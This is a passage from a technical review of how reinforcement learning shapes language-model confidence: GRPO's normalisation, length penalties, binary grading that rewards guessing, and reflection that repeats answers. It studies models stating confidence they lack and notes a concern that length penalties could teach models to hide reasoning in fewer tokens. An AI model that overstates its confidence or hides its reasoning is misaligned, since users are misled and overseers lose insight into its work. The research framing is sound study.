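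When the model states its confidence after its answer, the reward is already fixed. Every confidence figure it could write gets the same advantage, so the updates cancel out on average. The formula for the penalised optimum gives the same result. Because the reward does not depend on the figure, the optimal model writes each figure, after a given trace and answer, exactly as often as the reference model did. An outcome reward therefore neither pushes stated confidence up nor corrects it. If a model states 60% and is right 60% of the time, and training then raises its accuracy to 80%, an unchanged 60% is too low.

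Doubt expressed before the answer is different. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces wording that tends to accompany right answers. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, the two correct ones don't hedge and the six wrong ones hedge heavily. Training then makes unhedged wording more likely, and the change may spread to questions where hesitation was warranted, making the model overconfident. The strength of this effect depends on how doubt correlates with error in the model's own samples, so the outcome reward alone does not determine it.

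Developers can close the gap by scoring the model's stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues do with a Brier term, but few seem to check whether they need to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included some.

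### Guessing instead of abstaining

Right-or-wrong grading also affects whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and gives "I don't know" a 0. They observe that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about the right answer. At least one answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

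As an example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has an expected score of about 1/365 under binary grading, which is still better than the zero for admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it partial credit.

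A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive only if abstaining avoids the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t*, awarding 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1, so a model with 60% credence in the answer 15 should give it, for an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.

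Changing the reward can change how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave 1 point for either a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of GPQA. On the PopQA questions it still answered, its accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 22.3% before training. The GPQA figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

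Under that reward, abstaining on every question would have earned full marks. The trained model abstained on far fewer, so an optimum shows which way a reward pushes a model but not where training will stop. The same caution applies to the 99.2% in the commitment example.

The guessing argument also supports only limited conclusions about credence, because binary grading rewards a definite answer regardless of how probable the model considers it. A model can give a birthday while assigning it a probability of 1/365. Binary grading can therefore produce definite-sounding answers from a model whose internal credence is low, which is the pattern described by the reporting hypothesis.

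### Overconfidence from GRPO's division step

Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This log score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but models trained with GRPO still became extremely overconfident.

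The cause is a step in the usual GRPO formula. After subtracting the group's mean reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation (plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero):

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf r)+\epsilon}$$

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.8. The higher forecast scores 0.134 better if the event happens and 0.405 worse if it doesn't. On average it scores worse, since 0.7 × 0.134 − 0.3 × 0.405 = −0.028, so without the division, training would favour the correct forecast of 0.7.

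But in a group split evenly between two rewards, each reward lies one standard deviation from the mean, no matter how far apart they are. After the division, the forecast of 0.8 has an advantage of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. That averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training now favours 0.8. The division has removed the information that a miss loses three times as much as a hit gains. In such a group, the proper scoring rule works like a right-or-wrong reward and pushes forecasts towards the extreme in the same way.

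For the general case, let *p* be the true probability and *p̂* a forecast. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[A(\hat p)]\approx \frac{p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

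If both denominators were 1, this would be the true advantage. Omitting the division gives the true advantage multiplied by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the group size, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

When forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are about equal and the division does little harm. It does more harm when the forecasts gather on one side of 0.5. If they are mostly high, their scores differ little when the event happens and a lot when it doesn't, so σ₀ exceeds σ₁ and the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. The forecasts then rise, which widens the difference between σ₀ and σ₁ and shrinks the penalty further.

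A formula from Ye and colleagues makes it possible to follow this loop. They show that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probability of each outcome with a distorted one, proportional to the true probability divided by that outcome's σ + ε. If the forecasts cluster tightly around a value *f*, and ε is negligible, the distorted probability *p̃* satisfies

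$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{f}{1-f}$$

If an event's true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are already at 0.7, the updates push them towards 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, then to 0.97, and so on until they hit the highest value allowed. For events with a true probability below 0.5, the target moves towards zero in the same way. A reward based on the Brier score gives the same formula, which is consistent with the similar bias that Bereket and Leskovec found when they simulated advantages with that score.

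#### The two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and two other algorithms that do not divide. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a prediction from a separately trained model.

Their synthetic experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each category, a minimal "language model" chose one of 99 tokens, each representing a probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

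In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on a large dataset from experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes and measured how the cells' gene activity changed. The model had to estimate the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. The test used genes left out of training, and half the cases were positive.

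| Algorithm | What it subtracts from the reward | Divides by standard deviation | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic / CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | Yes | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% / 67% |
| GRPO without division | Group mean | No | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% / 68% |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | No | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% / 68% |
| PPO | Predicted reward | No | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% / 67% |

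In the synthetic experiment, the model trained with ordinary GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. These forecasts favored the correct outcome 75% of the time but with 99% confidence, which accounts for the error of 0.24. Accuracy did not suffer, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. But the forecasts no longer distinguished a category with a true rate of 0.55 from one with a rate of 0.95.

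The CRISPR comparison somewhat favours the other algorithms. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated those algorithms at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, because they wanted to see where it would converge. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have been less overconfident.

The follow-up by Ye and colleagues used a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched a news archive before forecasting events from Polymarket. They trained it with and without the division and kept everything else the same. Many of the questions have more than two possible outcomes, and their Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. The untrained model had scored 0.731 and uniform guessing 0.771, so training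 with the division made the model's forecasts worse.

Some of that gap comes from the 121 of 3,188 outputs that were invalid and received the worst possible score. A second pair of runs, rewarded with the log score, had almost no invalid outputs and showed the same gap, 0.779 against 0.687. The choice of most likely outcome was about equally accurate in both pairs. With more than two outcomes, the division can in principle flatten a forecast or shift it towards the wrong outcome, but in these runs it made forecasts too extreme.

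#### How far the bias extends

In all these experiments, chance or missing information kept the model from knowing the outcome, and the reward scored a probability. In most mathematics training, by contrast, the answer is fixed and the reward depends only on whether the model gives it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in this case the division makes GRPO in large groups maximise 2 arcsin √*s* instead of *s*, where *s* is the model's probability of solving a question. This gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, but both objectives are highest when the model solves every question.

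The same holds for the ambiguous counting questions. If the model answers 15 with probability π, the GRPO objective is 0.4 × 2 arcsin √π plus a constant, which is still highest at π = 1. The division therefore doesn't raise the final level of commitment above what an outcome reward already favours, so it is a poor explanation for overconfidence in models trained only on right-or-wrong mathematics rewards.

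GRPO's division complicates experiments that change the reward. A researcher might replace an outcome reward with a proper scoring rule but keep the division, find that the model is still overconfident, and conclude that training was not responsible. The division alone could have caused the overconfidence. For this reason, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) omit the division from their calibration method in *C²GSPG*.

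Clay and colleagues found another case in which certainty grew without being rewarded. They trained a fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo 3 on only 100 mathematics prompts, rewarding its answers at random. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, yet the model's next-token predictions became slightly more certain. Their explanation is that a model samples its most likely responses most often, so those responses receive the most reward by chance, and repetition over a few prompts makes them even more likely. When they used 10,000 varied prompts, the model became less certain. Greater certainty after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward favoured certainty.

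### From a high level to a rising trajectory

All of these arguments concern the level of confidence after training. High confidence does not imply drift, because a model could be 99% confident from the first token to the last.

If credence means the probability that the model will eventually answer 15, given the trace so far and assuming it continues to write as usual, then credence cannot predictably rise. This probability is an average over the model's own possible continuations, so it automatically satisfies the martingale property. The outcome reward acts on the same probability, since π(15) is its value at the start of the trace. If training raises π(15) to 99%, the probability averages 99% across traces at the start, in the middle and at the end.

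A rise in confidence can appear only in another measure, such as forced answers or stated confidence. Suppose that before training, the model chose 15 in 70% of forced answers, both with no trace and after a full one. Suppose also that training raised the rate after a full trace to 99%. If the rate with no trace stayed at 70%, the model's confidence drifts, because it now rises by 29 points along each trace while 15 is still right 70% of the time. If training also raised the rate with no trace to 99%, confidence stays flat along the trace and the model shows premature confidence instead. The outcome reward is the same in both cases, so predicting drift also requires assuming that training sharpens early confidence less than late confidence.

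That assumption doesn't follow from how GRPO treats tokens. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its length normalisation varies between responses but not within them, so a difference between early and late tokens would have to come from somewhere else.

It could arise because the model always finishes its trace before answering during training, so no update acts directly on the answer it would give if interrupted. Habits learned for final answers may still spread to early ones, since the same network produces both, but not necessarily completely.

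The KL penalty could also protect the early part of the trace. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that uses the majority answer among the model's own responses in place of an answer key. It argues that reinforcing the answer tokens directly is a shortcut to agreement that incurs little penalty, whereas collapsing the reasoning means changing tokens throughout the trace, which incurs a penalty that grows at least in proportion to the trace's length. In the counting example, moving a single answer token from 70% to 99% adds 0.31 to the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.03 for a gain in expected reward of 0.12. A change that added 0.01 at each of 1,000 reasoning tokens would incur a penalty of 1, which is larger than the gain. This explanation doesn't apply to training without a KL penalty. Even with the penalty, early credence could change without much change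 in the wording of the trace.

An experiment in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) fits the idea that commitment pressure falls mainly on the answer. The researchers rewarded a model's reasoning on ChaosNLI, a dataset that records how human annotators divided over each item. One reward was proper, meaning that its expected value was highest when the model's probabilities matched the annotators' split. The other scored a sampled answer, which should favour the most common label. The researchers expected the proper reward to bring the model closer to the annotators, but the sampled-answer reward brought it closer, with an average divergence of 0.0628 against 0.0649. They conclude that whether the reward is proper matters where training acts on the answer distribution itself. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test why the expected effect was missing.

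Binary grading could explain drift in expressed confidence more directly. A model loses no reward for expressing doubt in its opening paragraphs if the trace ends in a definite answer, but it can't earn the point if doubt leads it to abstain. It could therefore learn to end decisively while keeping a hesitant opening, with no change in its internal credence.

Training could just as plausibly produce the opposite pattern. In the counting example, the model is uncertain whether leading zeros count, and it usually settles that in the first few lines of a trace. The rest of the trace follows from that choice, so the model can commit to 15 only by making the same choice nearly every time. Training would then act on the opening of the trace, and an answer forced soon afterwards would already show 99% confidence.

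## Length penalties and length bias in training

Reinforcement learning also changes how much a model writes before it answers, and confidence can drift further over a longer trace. Some of this change can be unintended, because the usual GRPO formula contains a length term that favours long wrong answers. Developers can also change the length deliberately by reducing the reward for every token the model writes.

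### GRPO's length normalisation

Standard GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, its objective is

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

Here |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*, and ρ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. Each token therefore gets a weight of *A*ᵢ/|*y*ᵢ|. In the earlier group of eight answers to the digit question, the two right answers had an advantage of 0.75 and the six wrong ones an advantage of −0.25. The weight of each token then depends on the length of the response:

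| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0075 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong | −0.0025 | −0.00025 |

When training divides by response length, it pushes down a wrong response with a tenth of the weight it gives to one a tenth as long. Without the division, both would get equal weight. Over many updates, the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

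Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), when many researchers took growing response length as a sign that models were learning to reason. They removed the length term and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version of the algorithm, using a right-or-wrong reward.

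Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so the length term does not account for all the growth. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the gains in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth, and its wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were substantially shorter. The two versions also differ in a second term, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from the length term alone.

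Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the problem in PPO. All five open-source implementations they checked divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes longer responses to this division combined with GRPO's equal credit for every token. But equal credit on its own gives the ordinary gradient of expected reward, which has no built-in preference for length, so the bias must come from the division.

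#### How much the length term matters

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It keeps the division by the standard deviation and changes only the averaging, from GRPO's separate average for each response to a single average over all the tokens in a group, as in the later algorithm DAPO. With GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave wrong answers that were much longer than its right ones. Its responses to the same prompt varied greatly in length, which makes GRPO's averaging matter more. Training was stable on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces and whose response lengths varied less than half as much.

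Other measurements suggest a weaker effect. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers on 100 grade-school problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of standard GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias minor in GRPO because the signals from right and wrong responses roughly balance. That balance limits the effect on average length, but right answers could still get shorter while wrong ones get longer.

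The same division can even shorten responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, an algorithm that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. With everything else the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. They argue that GSPO's limits discard more of the signal from wrong responses, so the preference for short correct answers dominates.

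Long wrong answers also occur without any of this training. If reinforcement learning were their main cause, length should separate right answers from wrong ones better in reasoning models than in others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested this on eight models and a set of mathematics problems, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average AUROC for length was 0.872 in the reasoning models and 0.878 in the others. Hard problems probably produce both long responses and errors in any model. However, the comparison is between different models, and AUROC does not measure how much longer the wrong answers are.

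Researchers can now easily avoid the length term, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's correction makes the updates noisier. The paper also attributes the length bias to GRPO's averaging choices, not to right-or-wrong rewards themselves.

#### From longer traces to rising confidence

The length term affects how long wrong traces are, but not what the model concludes from each step. Suppose that every 100 tokens of re-checking closes a tenth of the remaining gap to certainty. Confidence in a wrong answer that starts at 60% then reaches 64% after 100 tokens and 86% after 1,000. If re-checking leaves confidence unchanged, it stays at 60% at either length. Length normalisation can therefore explain rising confidence only if the added text raises confidence.

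Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning increases overconfidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found more overconfidence with more reasoning, while *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found more moderate confidence on tasks with several solutions.

When added text raises confidence, the length term amplifies a fault, caused by something else, in how the model updates its confidence. Removing the term should shorten wrong traces and lower their final confidence, but confidence should still rise by the same amount per 100 tokens. A forced-answer probe at evenly spaced fractions of each trace could miss this unchanged rate, because confidence would rise more between probes in a longer trace even if the model updated in the same way.

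### Rewards that subtract a cost per token

Developers add length penalties to save computation. A typical version, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, use as their starting point, applies only to right answers:

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma|y| & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If γ is 0.0002, a right answer gets a reward of 0.98 after 100 tokens and 0.80 after 1,000. Suppose the model has written 1,000 tokens and is 60% confident that the answer is 15. Answering now has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. After another 500 tokens, a right answer would get only 0.7, so continuing increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being right above 0.48 / 0.7, or about 69%. The penalty therefore discourages checks that cannot change the answer, but also useful checks whose benefit is too small to offset it.

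A length penalty favours early commitment but not, by itself, overconfidence. A model that stops reasoning at 60% confidence to save tokens could still report 60%. Overconfidence appears if accuracy falls and reported confidence does not fall with it, which is possible because this reward does not score confidence.

A length penalty can also discourage hedging. A sentence such as "I am not sure whether leading zeros count" uses tokens, so removing it raises the reward if it does not help the model find the answer. This pressure is clearest when all eight responses in a group are right. Every advantage would be zero without the penalty, so any difference in reward comes from length alone, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference into a strong training signal.

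A length penalty could remove expressions of doubt without targeting them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that the number of hedging words predicted which of Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers were right with an AUROC of 0.807. After correcting for response length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Hedging was informative mainly because it increased with response length, so a penalty that compresses lengths could remove a useful warning sign.

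#### Effects on accuracy and agreement

Length penalties can reduce accuracy even when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Peng and colleagues applied a plain linear penalty to two small reasoning models. On GSM8K, one model's average response fell from 1,683 to 421 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The other model's average response fell from 1,700 to 224 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

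Nohara and colleagues got a better result with a different penalty, one that is weaker on questions the model rarely solves. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems using about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. The effect on accuracy thus depends on the penalty's form and strength.

Nohara and colleagues also measured how often repeated samples differed from the most common answer, which is 1 minus the sampled confidence in that answer. Among the versions of Qwen3-4B-Base they trained, those with shorter responses gave more consistent answers on the MATH-500 problems, but their most common answer was right less often. Shorter reasoning therefore shifted this model towards overconfidence. In two other models, consistency was highest at intermediate lengths and fell when responses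 became very short, so a stronger length penalty does not always make answers more uniform.

### A controlled test of a length penalty

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested directly whether a length penalty changes stated confidence. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training, and trained it with GRPO on general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a network that scores responses according to learned preferences instead of checking them against an answer key. From its score *R*_RM they subtracted a penalty:

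$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

The length penalty, λ, was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and each setting was run with four random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

To measure calibration, they asked each model 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it give a probability with each answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers matched the key. They also tested multiple-choice accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

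| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
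| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |

With the strong penalty, the model stated higher confidence, gave fewer right answers and became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. All these changes were statistically significant. The results for λ = 4 are in the same direction but less certain.

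Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of the 19-point increase, and higher stated confidence for the other 4. The gap grew mainly because the model didn't lower its confidence as its answers got worse.

The runs without a penalty used the same starting model, reward model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the other runs. Their calibration error was 0.25, close to the starting model's 0.26. Adding the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, therefore caused the overconfidence in this set-up.

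Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty pushed the model towards confident wording. Earlier research had found that reward models score confident wording higher and can give correct answers lower scores when they hedge. If hedging also makes answers longer, a model can raise its reward under the penalty by dropping the hedges and sounding sure. The study did not directly test whether the reward model's bias drove the change, and it did not measure refusals, which could have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

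The explanation may not apply to mathematics training with an outcome reward, which gives no credit for a confident tone. Accuracy can still fall in that setting, as it did in the GSM8K runs, and stated confidence may again not fall with it. The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one training dataset. It ran for only 600 LoRA steps, so the stable calibration at λ = 0 does not rule out overconfidence after longer training without a penalty.

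The experiment recorded only one stated confidence per answer, so it shows a change in the level of confidence but not how confidence changed as the model reasoned. It also cannot separate the reporting hypothesis from trained updating, because that would require a measure of internal credence.

How a length penalty affects confidence over a reasoning trace depends on how the model saves tokens. If the model reasons as before but stops sooner, and its reasoning tends to raise its confidence, then confidence has less time to rise. The model could instead settle on an answer at the start and write only a brief justification. Forcing it to answer early would then show premature confidence. If the model cuts hedges from the opening, its expressed confidence would start higher even if its internal confidence stayed the same. In each case confidence rises less within the trace, so a length penalty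 is a poor explanation for confidence that starts low and climbs.

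## Reflection that repeats an answer already reached

In the digit example, the model's confidence rises from 60% to 95% while it repeats a count it has already done. An outcome reward could have taught the model to write those repeats even if they never helped it. Whether the repeats also explain the drift depends on how they affect the model's credence and whether models wrote them before reinforcement learning.

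### How training can keep text that does no work

Caleb Biddulph argues in the online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that much of what reasoning models write is vestigial, a leftover of the process that produced it. Reinforcement learning scores whole traces without identifying which sentences earned the reward. A sentence that tends to appear in successful traces therefore becomes more common whether or not it caused the success, and nothing removes it later if it does no harm.

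A short calculation shows when this happens under GRPO. Suppose a share *p* of the responses to one prompt contain a re-check. Those responses are right with probability *s*₁ and the others with probability *s*₀. Apart from the effect of GRPO's length normalisation, the pressure on re-checking depends on the average advantage of the responses that contain it:

$$s_1-\bigl[p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0\bigr]=(1-p)(s_1-s_0)$$

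If re-checking is unrelated to success, the average advantage of responses that re-check is zero. Successful responses reinforce re-checking as much as failed ones discourage it, so it can become more common only by chance. But suppose that half the responses re-check, and that 35% of those are right compared with 15% of the rest. Their average advantage is then +0.10, and re-checking becomes more common. The re-checks need not have caused the difference in accuracy. A model that gets lost halfway never reaches an answer to re-check, so re-checking could simply be a sign that the model reached one. However, the difference has to exist among responses to the same prompt, because GRPO compares only those. It isn't enough for models to re-check more on easy questions.

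Biddulph's main example is a model trained to act as a loan officer. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model applied the rule but wrote irrelevant reasoning that did not mention it. Andy Arditi, who had built the set-up with colleagues, then tested whether the model needed its reasoning. When the model reasoned first, 99.5% of its recommendations agreed with the rewarded rule. When Arditi made it answer at once, 73.6% agreed under the original instructions, which still asked for an analysis, and 81.3% agreed under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

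Biddulph concludes that the model can mostly do without its reasoning, and attributes the drop in agreement to the unfamiliar format. Changing the instructions raised agreement by almost 8 points, which partly supports that explanation. But the figures also fit the possibility that the reasoning helps the model reach some of its answers. If guessing would agree with the rule half the time, the immediate answers kept only 48% and 63% of the trained model's lead over guessing.

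Other versions of the loan experiment give better evidence that correlation matters. The hidden rule sometimes depended on another attribute, such as income. Reinforcement learning tended to make the model mention that attribute more if mentioning it correlated with right answers before training, and less if it correlated with wrong ones. For instance, under a rule that rewards approving applicants with negative net income, a model that mentions income will usually treat a high income as a good sign and answer wrongly.

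In the comments on the essay, one reader guessed that useless text would mostly disappear if developers trained on outcome rewards with a strong length penalty and tested the model on familiar inputs, noting that DeepSeek-R1 had no such penalty and reasons at great length. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work and expected the loan model to end up writing no reasoning at all. He advised against the penalty, though, because a model might learn to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. Another reader doubted that the argument covers problems too hard to solve without written steps, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might work out five lines at a time internally and still write all twenty. Nobody in the exchange tested these predictions.

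Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the broader idea on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. They applied a forced-answer probe after every token and compared the probability *p*ₖ of its final answer at that point with the probability *p*_T after the full trace of *T* tokens:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\bigl(p_k,\,p_T\bigr)$$

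JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A score near zero means the answer was about as likely before the trace as after it, so the confidence trajectory is flat.

They then trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B, with an outcome reward. The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained a copy of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the trace ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, the copy did better by about 5 percentage points. On the remaining tasks, the model that reasoned did better by 18 points. Outcome rewards can therefore leave in place reasoning that has little influence on the answer, although the score rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

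Reflection that only repeats an answer poorly explains a rise in internal credence, because the trajectory would then be flat when the model is forced to answer at successive points in its reasoning. Such reflection could still make expressed confidence drift, as the reporting hypothesis describes.

### How often re-checking changes the answer

Kang and colleagues measured what models gain by continuing after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Given the question, a language model read each trace line by line and marked every line that gave a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. A program graded each candidate answer, and the researchers counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection.

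More than 90% of reflections confirmed an answer the model had already reached. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A calibrated model's average confidence can rise only as much as its accuracy, so it should rise by 1.4 to 3.5 points after the first answer. In the digit example, confidence rises by 35 points.

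The value of a single re-check depends on how often it would catch an error. Suppose a check never overturns a right answer and exposes a wrong one with probability *c*. If an answer with credence *b* survives the check, its credence should become

$$b'=\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

Raising confidence from 60% to 95% after one check requires *c* to be about 92%. In the models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, a wrong candidate was followed by a right one only 4% to 6% of the time. With *c* at 5%, confidence should rise from 60% to 61%. This estimate somewhat undervalues re-checking, because a check can also expose an error without finding the right answer, but the gap between 5% and 92% is too large for that to matter much.

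The fine-tuning experiments show how a model can learn this habit while gaining little from it directly. Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cut them at each of the first six appearances, and had the original model write the ending. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces cut at the sixth appearance than on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. The researchers suggest that longer traces show the model more ways to solve a problem.

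Raising the share of training problems whose trace contained a real correction, from 0% to 100%, did not make the fine-tuned models better at fixing wrong answers either.

Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

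This method does not count checking done before the first answer, which may be more useful. *FoE* (2026) reports that within the first solution, 67.1% of the responses to an error were true corrections. Another 32.4% were fake corrections, which edit the wording but keep reasoning from the same mistake. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were the most common responses. In one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reflection was also 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first.

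Studies disagree on whether models re-check more when a problem is harder. Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easier benchmarks, as did *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which describes much reflection as repeated checking of intermediate results. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found more words such as "wait" and "hmm" on harder datasets. Both findings can be true, since hard problems produce longer traces with more words of every kind. Frequent re-checking on easy problems looks like a habit unrelated to need, but it could also arise because the model reaches an answer early and has plenty of room left to continue.

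### Doubt in the text and doubt in the model

A re-check may express real doubt even if it doesn't change the answer. Boppana and colleagues had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the visible text and identify which answer, if any, the trace had settled on. They compared its judgements with the results of their activation probe and forced answers to look for a mismatch.

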